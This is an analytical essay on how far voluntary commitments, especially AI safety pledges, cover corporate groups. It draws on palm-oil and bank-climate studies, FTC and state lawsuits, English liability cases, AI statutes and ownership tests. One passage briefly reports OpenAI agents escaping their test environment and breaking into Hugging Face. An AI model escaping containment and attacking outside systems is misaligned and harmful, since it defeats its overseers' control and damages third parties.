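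Forest clearing for palm oil in Indonesia has fallen since the mid-2010s. Mongabay reported in May 2026 that satellite analysis by the mapping group TheTreeMap found 31,073 hectares of clearing in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. TheTreeMap attributed about a third of it to companies linked to the Fangiono family. The definition of a corporate group can therefore determine whether a pledge covers a large share of the remaining clearing.

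Owners can also get around these pledges without hiding a company. Most NDPE policies cover only palm oil, so a grower can clear forest for timber or sugar cane and still sell palm oil to the same buyers. Unilever and Hershey have adopted stricter rules that apply across commodities.

Clearing has fallen over the long term, but that does not show that the pledges caused the fall. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector*, tested whether they did, using the difference-in-differences method that Akey and Appel used for pollution. They linked plantation areas to the mills they supplied and the companies that owned those mills, then compared forest loss before the pledges with forest loss once companies were carrying them out.

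| Mill owner's position | Plantation areas | Yearly forest loss, 2001–2012 | Yearly forest loss, 2018–2020 | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-deforestation pledge | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| No pledge | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

Companies with pledges mostly kept them, but forest loss fell by almost as much where mill owners had made no pledge. The pledges reduced forest loss by an estimated 0.12 percentage points a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error is about 1.3 points either way, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

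Stigler and colleagues suggest that low palm oil prices and government restrictions discouraged everyone from clearing forest. By 2012, forest also covered only about 11% of the pledged plantation areas, so there was little left to protect. The pledges might matter more if prices rose or the government relaxed its rules. They might also have led growers without pledges to stop clearing to keep potential buyers, in which case the comparison would understate the pledges' effect.

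Earlier research had seemed more encouraging. The Stockholm Environment Institute reported that exporters with pledges had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors in 2018–2020. Robert Heilmayr led that research and also worked on the 2026 study. The earlier research compared companies after they had made their pledges, so it could not show whether the pledges caused the difference. Heilmayr said of the newer findings that "these companies aren't unique" (Tasoff, 2026, *Declines in deforestation aren’t driven by corporate sustainability pledges*).

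The 2026 study did not look for undeclared sister companies. If a family had moved its clearing from a company with a pledge to one without a pledge, the comparison would have made the pledges look more effective than they were. But the main comparison left out many plantation areas that had no known link to a mill, so some undeclared companies may be missing from it altogether.

The study also found that refiners' pledges, which cover their suppliers, reached 86% of the plantation areas that the researchers could link to a mill, while mill owners' pledges, which cover their own mills, reached 46%. But only 54% of the trading links between refiners and mills lasted throughout the three years studied, compared with 91% of ownership links. A company that makes a promise about its suppliers therefore has to keep track of a changing list of firms.

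### What banks count in their climate pledges

The gap in bank climate pledges depends less on who owns a company than on which services the bank counts. An oil company can borrow from a bank or raise money by selling bonds to investors. A bank that underwrites the bonds arranges the sale and often agrees to buy any that investors don't want. It earns a fee, but the bonds usually end up with investors, so they don't appear among the bank's loans.

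Suppose a bank called Juniper lends oil companies $10 billion and underwrites $10 billion of their bonds each year, then pledges to halve its lending to them. If it cuts its loans to $5 billion and increases its underwriting to $15 billion, it keeps the pledge while helping the companies raise as much money as before. Juniper's asset-management subsidiary can also buy oil companies' bonds for its clients if the pledge covers only the bank's own money.

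The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in 2021, originally required members to set targets for lending but not for underwriting. It extended the requirement to underwriting in 2024. It did not require targets for money that banks managed for clients, although asset managers could join a separate alliance. The alliance closed in October 2025, after the largest American banks had left.

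A bank that counts underwriting can still lower its reported emissions by replacing a loan with a bond sale. Under an industry accounting standard published in 2023, a bank counts only 33% of the emissions associated with bonds and shares that it helps to sell. Supporters of counting only part of the emissions argue that the bank holds the bonds only briefly and that the investors who buy them should also count the emissions.

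*Business as Usual* (Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used official records of bank loans in 19 European countries to compare lending by banks with and without climate commitments. Committed banks had reduced credit to high-priority polluting sectors by 20% since 2018, but the other banks had changed their lending in much the same way. The results rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6% by the committed banks. Borrowers were also no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank made a commitment.

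By contrast, Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró used international data in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (2022) and found that high-emitting companies received less credit after their banks committed to cut emissions. The companies did not then reduce their emissions. The European study has more complete loan records but covers fewer countries. Neither study shows that banks deliberately moved clients from loans to bonds to meet their targets.

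### How far the comparison with AI goes

In palm oil, satellites show which forest has been cleared, and the dispute is about who controlled the company that cleared it, which is harder for outsiders to see. The leading AI developers' parent companies and main investors are mostly known, but much of what the developers do is hidden. Outsiders can test a public model, but they can't see an internal safety review or a model running on a classified network.

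Transferring an AI model to another company is also easier than transferring land or a factory. A company that sells a polluting plant gives it up, but a developer can send a copy of its model weights to an affiliate and keep using the original, so both can release products based on the same model. The affiliate still needs powerful computers and usually a licence, but it doesn't have to develop the model again. The environmental studies may therefore understate how quickly an AI company could move an activity outside a commitment's coverage, and they provide no reliable way to calculate how often AI companies do so.

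Leading AI developers are easier to monitor because there are few of them. Six companies signed the September 2026 White House accord, whereas Stigler and colleagues had to trace 2,644 plantation areas and 1,222 mills. An auditor could follow each developer's models, contracts and affiliates in far more detail. This advantage shrinks once developers sell their models through cloud platforms or publish the weights, because thousands of other companies may then use the models.

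The small number of developers also makes it harder to measure whether commitments work. No comparable statistical study of AI companies appears to exist. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments did not compare signatories' conduct before and after signing with that of similar companies that had made no commitments. Most leading American developers signed within the same few months of 2023, so few suitable companies remain for comparison. Researchers could instead follow individual models through a corporate group if developers gave them access to the records.

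AI companies also face less pressure from buyers than palm oil growers do. A grower that abandons its forest pledge can lose access to most refiners, so its owners have a financial reason to keep the pledge and clear forest through another company. Google deleted its weapons pledge without a similar loss of customers. If governments or large customers required safety commitments from AI developers, deleting one would become more expensive, and moving the restricted work to an affiliate could become more attractive.

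## When the law holds one company to another's promise

If a company breaks a voluntary commitment, a regulator may treat the broken promise as deception, an injured person may sue, or a statute may require the company to follow its own policy. These laws differ in how far they apply to companies other than the one that made the promise.

### Promises that mislead consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, to hold companies to privacy policies they wrote voluntarily. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

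This test could help when a promise uses a brand name. Suppose Alder Labs advertises that "Alder never releases untested AI", and Alder Robotics then releases an untested model. Alder Labs might reply that it was speaking only for itself, but the FTC would ask what a reasonable customer took "Alder" to mean. If customers thought it meant the whole group, a narrower definition in the small print might not protect Alder Labs.

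Materiality may be harder to show. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, but not everything that readers infer from them. OpenAI's ban on military use stayed on its website while Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon under different rules. Readers could have inferred from the ban that no military could use the models, but the FTC would have had to show that this belief was likely to affect customers' decisions.

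Section 5 doesn't generally stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise about its future conduct, so Google's deletion of its weapons pledge in 2025 was probably not deceptive. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it claims to be keeping a promise it has broken.

### When courts treat linked companies as one

Under the "common enterprise" doctrine, courts in FTC cases can hold each of several linked companies liable for a deception by any one of them. Judges look for signs that the companies operate as a single business, such as common control, shared offices and staff, pooled money and joint advertising. The FTC does not have to prove the kind of abuse that courts normally require before they pierce the corporate veil.

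Many of these cases involve frauds whose owners move money between shell companies, but the FTC has also used the common enterprise doctrine against established businesses. It sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' payment details, alleging that the privacy policy overstated how well the group protected data. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss claims that the parent and two other Wyndham companies formed a common enterprise with the hotel company.

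The doctrine might apply to Alder Labs and Alder Robotics if they shared managers, a bank account and a marketing team. It would not apply to Birch, in which Alder Labs holds only 10%, or to Elm, an independent cloud company.

The doctrine also does not broaden the promise. If Alder Labs made clear that its promise to stay out of weapons covered only itself, and it kept that promise, there is no deception for which Alder Robotics could share liability.

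### Facebook and WhatsApp's privacy promises

In February 2014 Facebook announced that it would buy the messaging company WhatsApp. Mondaq explained that WhatsApp's privacy policy promised not to use people's information for advertising, or sell it for marketing, without their consent. That April Jessica Rich, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its promises after the sale. infoDOCKET's *FTC Notifies Facebook, WhatsApp of Privacy Obligations in Light of Proposed Acquisition* (2014) quotes the letter as saying that if WhatsApp broke them, "both companies could be in violation of Section 5". Facebook might also breach an earlier FTC order against it.

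Facebook was at risk partly because of its own statements. In its letter, the FTC noted that Facebook and WhatsApp had both told consumers that WhatsApp would continue its privacy practices after the acquisition. A buyer that had said nothing would have had a better defence. The letter was also a warning from an official, not a court ruling.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that the change broke WhatsApp's promises, but the agency did not bring a deception case over it.

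The letter suggests that if Cedar buys Alder Labs, Alder Labs must keep its weapons pledge or openly withdraw it. But a safety pledge is probably easier to withdraw than a privacy promise. WhatsApp's users had already handed over their data on the old terms, so a change could affect information they could not take back, while Alder Labs' customers could stop buying its models.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

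The FTC is now using its consumer protection powers to investigate AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the probe on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

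Several states have gone further and sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Many of the alleged harms involve children.

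In these suits, the states also cite a voluntary commitment as evidence. They allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety partly by pledging to devote more of its computing power to safety research and then failing to do so. If a court accepts that argument, an unkept pledge could help prove deception even though no law required OpenAI to make it.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

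California's suit is more directly about the safety of AI development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such experiments under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

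| Action | Who faces it | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC investigation | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Demands for documents and testimony, October 2026 |
| Florida's suit | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Filed in June 2026; returned to state court in September |
| Suits by eight states | OpenAI | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| Texas's suit | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Filed in October 2026 |
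| California's suit | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Filed on 16 November 2026 |

*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports where the Florida case stands, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports the Texas suit. No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

Florida's suit shows how a state can try to hold several companies in one group liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes a separate role for each OpenAI entity, mainly to establish that a Florida court has power over it. The Foundation sets the safety mission and publishes the rules for how models should behave. OpenAI Group builds and markets ChatGPT, OpenAI OpCo runs its development and subscriptions, and OpenAI Holdings owns the technology. The complaint includes OpenAI Global because it is OpCo's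 direct parent and benefits from OpCo's business. This is the weakest of the five connections, since a parent is not ordinarily liable just because its subsidiary makes money.

Investigators can demand documents from more companies than courts can hold liable. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines "OpenAI" as six named entities together with their parents, subsidiaries and corporate affiliates. The six names do not include OpenAI Group PBC, the main commercial company, but the word "subsidiaries" covers it. This definition determines whose documents OpenAI must produce, but it does not make all those companies liable for one another.

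### Parent companies that publish policies for the whole group

In English law, a parent company's published policies can help an injured person sue the parent. The leading cases are about pollution by foreign subsidiaries.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the British company Vedanta over pollution from a copper mine owned by its subsidiary, Konkola Copper Mines. Vedanta argued that it owed the villagers no duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. The UK Supreme Court held that whether Vedanta owed this duty depended on how far it had used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the mine, and that owning the subsidiary was not enough.

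Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, explained how a group-wide policy could make a parent liable:

- The policy might contain a mistake that causes harm when a subsidiary follows it.
- The parent might take active steps, such as training and supervision, to make subsidiaries follow the policy.
- The parent might claim in published material to supervise its subsidiaries when it does not.

In the last situation, the parent could breach a responsibility it had publicly accepted by doing nothing. The Court relied partly on Vedanta's published statements about how it oversaw its subsidiaries.

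In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta sued Royal Dutch Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim against the parent, partly because Shell applied its standards to every subsidiary and so had not taken control of any particular one. The Supreme Court let the claim continue. It held that group-wide standards could give rise to a duty of care, and that Shell's internal documents might show how much the parent had managed the subsidiary in practice.

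Each ruling established only that the claimants had an arguable case, not that the parent was liable. Vedanta and Konkola later settled without admitting liability.

Suppose Alder Inc. announces that its safety team approves every model its group releases. Alder Robotics, another company in the group, then releases a model the team has never seen, and the model causes an accident. Under English law, the victim could argue that Alder Inc. had accepted responsibility for checking the model. The claim would depend on Alder Inc.'s own conduct, as the claims against Google did in the Character.AI litigation.

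Only someone who has suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers can use this route, so a person who merely objects to an army using the model could not sue. American courts may also be less receptive, because *Bestfoods* lets a parent set general policies without becoming liable for a subsidiary's cleanup costs.

### How AI laws treat corporate groups

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework for its own frontier models and comply with it. A developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it.

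The revenue rule stops a high-revenue group from avoiding the duties by putting its AI work in a low-revenue subsidiary. If Alder Labs has revenue of $50 million and the rest of the group has $30 billion, Alder Labs still counts as a large developer.

But the duties themselves don't extend to affiliates. They apply to the person that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Alder Robotics would become a developer with duties of its own if it trained such a model, but not if it only used the one Alder Labs trained. It is less clear what would happen if Alder Robotics trained that model further, because the law counts later modifications towards a model's total computing power but does not specify whether the company that makes them becomes a developer.

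A second gap appears when a model moves within a group. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available to "a third party". The law does not specify whether a sister company is a third party. If it isn't, Alder Labs could hand a new model to Alder Robotics without publishing a report. Alder Labs' framework would still have to cover the catastrophic risks of using the model internally.

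New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this test with California's approach, including its $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue. As in California, the duties fall on the developer. The act takes effect in January 2027.

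The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. A cloud company that only resells the model is therefore unlikely to be its provider, but the original provider keeps its duties. The definition doesn't automatically include the provider's parent or sister companies.

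| Law | How affiliates count | Who has the duties | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Their turnover may count towards the maximum fine | The provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

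Under the EU law, the size of a fine could depend heavily on how courts define the company. Suppose Alder Labs has a turnover of €200 million and the whole group has €20 billion. Three per cent of Alder Labs' turnover is €6 million, so the maximum fine would be the fixed amount of €15 million. If courts counted the whole group as the company, the maximum would be three per cent of the group's turnover, or €600 million.

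EU competition law bases fines on the turnover of an "undertaking", which can include a parent and all its subsidiaries, and the EU's highest court has applied the same idea to data protection fines. The AI Act's general rules on fines also use the word "undertaking". But its separate rule for providers of general-purpose models refers only to "their" worldwide turnover, so it is unclear whether the group's turnover would count.

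### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If courts and regulators can use a group-wide promise against a parent company, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. OpenAI's two safety frameworks provide some evidence for this worry.

OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes this document as a weaker version of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. It omits the voluntary framework's promise to stop development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, where the voluntary framework provides for outside evaluations.

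However, OpenAI did not withdraw the more ambitious document, and Anthropic has kept its detailed voluntary policy alongside a thinner one for California. So far, legal liability seems to have led these companies to write a second, more cautious promise rather than stop making promises. The evidence is also indirect, because in both cases a developer is liable for its own conduct, not its affiliates'. A company might also write a minimal compliance document even if it did not fear being sued over its other promises.

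Companies that supervise their subsidiaries badly have the most reason to avoid making a group-wide safety pledge. Suppose such a pledge would earn Alder Inc. an extra $20 million a year from cautious customers, and a breach would cost it $500 million in damages. If Alder supervises its subsidiaries well and the yearly chance of a breach is 2%, the expected cost is $10 million a year, so the pledge is worth making. If it supervises them badly and the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $50 million a year, and Alder is better off making no pledge.

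On these numbers, liability discourages promises from the company that is less likely to keep them. The public loses some protection if that company would have kept its promise most of the time, but also avoids relying on a promise that nobody was checking.

A company that publishes no safety commitments can still face legal risk. Under *Vedanta*, a parent that runs its subsidiary's safety work can owe a duty of care even if it has published nothing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban could apply to a voluntary policy as well as to the required framework.

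### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring needed the approval of its non-profit's board, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged it in court. Both officials supervise charities, so they could bargain over the non-profit's role. In return for not objecting, they obtained promises much more specific than most voluntary commitments.

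The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains the California promises, has only two parties, the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, is not a party, and one clause limits the terms to "the Parties". The memorandum still affects the commercial company in other ways.

| Entity | How the California memorandum affects it |
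| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Bound directly, as a party |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Reached through its certificate of incorporation, a contract with the Foundation, and directors whom the Foundation appoints |
| Companies that OpenAI controls | Subject to oversight by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Microsoft, other investors and customers | Not bound |

The certificate requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The contract gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on these issues. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

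If OpenAI Group ignored the committee, California could take the Foundation to court in San Francisco under the memorandum. To act against OpenAI Group itself, which runs ChatGPT but did not sign the memorandum, the state would probably need to rely on the Foundation's powers or on another law. This matters for one promise in the memorandum, which says that "OpenAI", defined as the non-profit and its subsidiaries, will keep taking measures that reduce risks to teenagers.

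The Foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto. Any sale of the group's material assets also needs the Foundation's approval. A non-exclusive licence to a model might not count as a sale, so a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection could go ahead without that approval.

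Delaware obtained similar promises, which its Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They include the committee's power over "OpenAI and its controlled affiliates". The published list doesn't specify which entity the state could sue if OpenAI broke the promises. Like California's memorandum, it gives the committee no authority over Microsoft.

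The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, weakened that criticism the following year when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had resisted.

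After the Hugging Face attack, Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes from its test environments, and no sign that the committee had its own staff. California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack in November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which California can use directly against the commercial company, and does not cite the memorandum.

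## Defining the corporate group a commitment covers

OpenAI's promises to Delaware extend to its "controlled affiliates", so the companies they cover depend on how control is defined. Regulators, accountants and campaigners have written several tests for whether companies belong to the same group, mostly to enforce sanctions, count emissions or trace deforestation. An AI developer could use any of these tests in a scope clause, but each would cover a different set of companies.

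To compare the tests, suppose that Alder Inc. signs a safety commitment on behalf of its "group". It has links with six companies:

- Alder Labs, which trains AI models and which Alder Inc. owns outright;
- Aspen, a medical AI joint venture in which Alder Inc. has 60% of the shares and votes, and a hospital company called Poplar has the rest;
- Maple, a start-up in which Aspen has 60% of the shares and votes;
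- Larch, another AI developer, in which Alder Inc. has 49% of the shares but no votes;
- Willow, a start-up in which Alder's venture fund has 8%;
- Elm, a cloud company that resells Alder Labs' models and has no owners in common with Alder.

Alder Inc. appoints most of Aspen's directors, but a contract gives Poplar full authority over Aspen's and Maple's day-to-day operations. Alder Inc. is entitled to 60% of Aspen's profits and, through Aspen, to 36% of Maple's (60% × 60%).

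### Owning at least half

American sanctions freeze the property of named people and companies, known as blocked persons. A blocked person might try to escape the sanctions by trading through a company that isn't on the list. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs the sanctions, addresses this in its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), under which the sanctions also cover any company that blocked persons own "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more". A voluntary commitment could use the same threshold, with the signatory in place of the blocked person.

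OFAC checks each link in an ownership chain rather than multiplying the percentages. In one of its examples, a blocked person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B. The person's economic share of B is only 25%, but the sanctions still apply to B because every link is at least 50%. For the same reason, Maple belongs to Alder's group despite the 36% figure.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, OFAC disregards a stake held through a company in which the blocked owner's holding is below the threshold, rather than attributing a proportion of it to the owner. Under this rule, if Alder Inc. owned 49% of a company that owned all of a second company, both would be outside the group. But a chain of four 50% holdings would bring the last company into the group, even though Alder's economic share of it would be about 6%.

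OFAC closed a gap in this rule in August 2014, when it began adding blocked persons' stakes together. Before then, it had informally advised that several blocked persons could together own half of a company without making it blocked, provided each held less than half, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. Adding stakes together makes sense for sanctions but works less well for voluntary commitments. If Alder and another signatory each owned 30% of a laboratory, the laboratory would be inside the boundary even if neither owner could make it comply.

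The remaining gap is control without majority ownership. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with companies that a blocked person controls in this way, and it can add such companies to its list later. A voluntary commitment usually has no authority that could add companies later.

A test based only on ownership would put OpenAI Group outside the OpenAI Foundation's corporate group. After the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation owned only about 26% of OpenAI Group but kept control through its special shares.

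### The export-control rule that is on hold

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations, mostly foreign, that can receive certain American goods and technology only under licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could escape the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, and it had to keep issuing rules to add names.

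Its replacement, the affiliates rule, appears in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). It applies the restrictions to any foreign company owned, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed entities. In one official example, listed Companies A and B own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. The rule covers both C and D, even though A and B's combined economic share of D is only 25%.

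The rule also covers cases where an exporter knows that a listed entity owns part of a customer but can't find out how much. The exporter must then determine the size of the stake, get a licence or find an exemption before it ships anything. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks, but neither automatically brings a company under the rule.

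The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, so the rule was not in force in early December 2026.

According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. The delay reflects trade diplomacy, so it is not evidence that the ownership test failed. Even during the suspension, BIS believes a company acting as a front for a listed entity would probably break the law.

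Kharon also points out that the rule applies only to companies below the listed entity, not to its parents. This would be a serious limit for a commitment that a subsidiary signs. If Alder Labs, rather than Alder Inc., had made the promise, a downward ownership test would cover only Alder Labs and leave out Alder Inc., Aspen and Maple.

### How Anthropic defines its customers' groups

In September 2025 Anthropic found that companies from China and other places where it does not offer its services were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations from using the company's services if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from those places. This includes any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly", by companies based there. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make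 its policy on supported regions part of each customer's contract.

The ban also covers customers who access Claude through another company's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

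Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%" is slightly narrower than the American government's "50 percent or more", so it would not cover a joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a French company. The announcement doesn't explain how to count indirect ownership. If a barred company held Alder Inc.'s position, multiplying the stakes would put Maple under the threshold, while checking each link separately would put it over.

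Both gaps matter less because the ban includes a general phrase about control, with majority ownership as only one example. But the phrase gives Anthropic more discretion, and a customer with several owners may not be able to predict whether the ban applies to it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains no comparable definition, but the ban shows that a developer can write an ownership test into its public rules when it wants to.

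### The power to direct a company

Legal definitions of "affiliate" usually depend on control. Under US securities rules, control is "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through votes, a contract or another source. California's SB 53 also uses control to decide which companies' revenue counts towards its threshold.

This test would put OpenAI Group in the same corporate group as the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation appoints its directors. It would also cover parents and sister companies, which a test that counts only the companies a developer owns would miss. If Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, they would have been affiliates even before SpaceX bought xAI.

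However, calling a company an affiliate doesn't give the signatory power over it, so a scope clause that includes parents and sister companies works best when the group's top parent company signs the commitment.

Control is also harder to verify than ownership, because it can depend on shareholder agreements that outsiders often can't read. Such an agreement might let Alder Inc. appoint Aspen's directors but require Poplar's consent to the budget, so each owner could argue that the other controlled Aspen.

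A company that wants influence without responsibility can exploit this uncertainty by avoiding formal rights and relying on a start-up's need for its money or computers. Under the securities definition, that influence would count as control only if it gave the company the power to direct the start-up. It might not, because a start-up that usually follows its investor's wishes may still be free to refuse.

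### What carbon accounting counts

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have to decide which emissions to count as their own. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026) summarises the main international rules, those of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. A company may count emissions by equity share, financial control or operational control.

Equity share reflects a company's economic interest, which the Protocol defines as "the extent of rights a company has to the risks and rewards" of an operation. A company has financial control if it can direct an operation's financial and operating policies to benefit from the operation's activities. It has operational control if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies at the operation".

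If Maple emits 1,000 tonnes a year, Alder Inc. reports 360 tonnes under equity share and all 1,000 under financial control. It reports none under operational control, because Poplar runs Maple. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in its guidance for Climate Leaders, a former voluntary programme, that the choice between these approaches makes no difference for a company with no partly owned operations.

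In an example from Deloitte's *Control Approach*, a company owns 50% of each of two joint ventures of the same size, but counts all the emissions of the one it controls financially and none of the other's. *Accounting for Carbon Emissions* (Kasperzak, Kureljusic and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the choice of method significantly affects the emissions companies report.

A company could therefore choose whichever method leaves out its highest-emitting joint ventures, but must then apply it consistently. It could also give up operational control of a venture by handing operations to a partner. The excluded emissions may still appear elsewhere in its accounts. In Deloitte's example, the company would consider its share of them in a separate category for investments. The AI commitments have no such category, so a model outside the boundary is not covered at all.

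Equity share is awkward for a safety promise, because Alder cannot test 36% of Maple's model the way it can report 36% of Maple's emissions. It could suit a promise about an amount, such as a share of computing power for safety research. For a duty that a company either performs or doesn't, the drafters would have to choose a minimum percentage, and the rule would again be an ownership threshold.

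The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes dropping the equity share option and recommending financial control. Companies could still use operational control alone but would have to disclose more. Where financial control gives an incomplete picture of a company's emissions, the draft recommends separately reporting any other emissions under its operational control. The organisation expects to publish the final standard by the end of 2027.

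The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, also recommends setting targets at the level of the parent company and requires a parent to include its subsidiaries' emissions. The equivalent for AI would be a commitment signed by Alphabet instead of Google, or by SpaceX instead of xAI. But the parent's accounting method determines which subsidiaries count, so the rule would still leave out Maple if Alder Inc. used operational control.

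### Eight signs of a shared group

The Accountability Framework is a set of guidelines for companies that trade in farm and forest products. Unlike most AI commitments, its *Company* (2022) defines a company as automatically including the corporate group it belongs to. Under that definition, "the company" in the White House's 2023 text would have covered the signer's corporate group, not just the legal entity that signed.

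Accountability Framework's *Corporate group* (2022) defines the group as all the legal entities linked to a company by "a relationship in which either party controls the actions or performance of the other". It lists eight factors to consider:

- formal ownership;
- a public declaration that the companies are linked;
- ownership or management by members of one family;
- contracts or finance that give one company control of another's performance;
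- extensive overlap between the companies' officials;
- operational control of land;
- owners hidden behind offshore companies or nominees, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf;
- shared addresses, assets or services.

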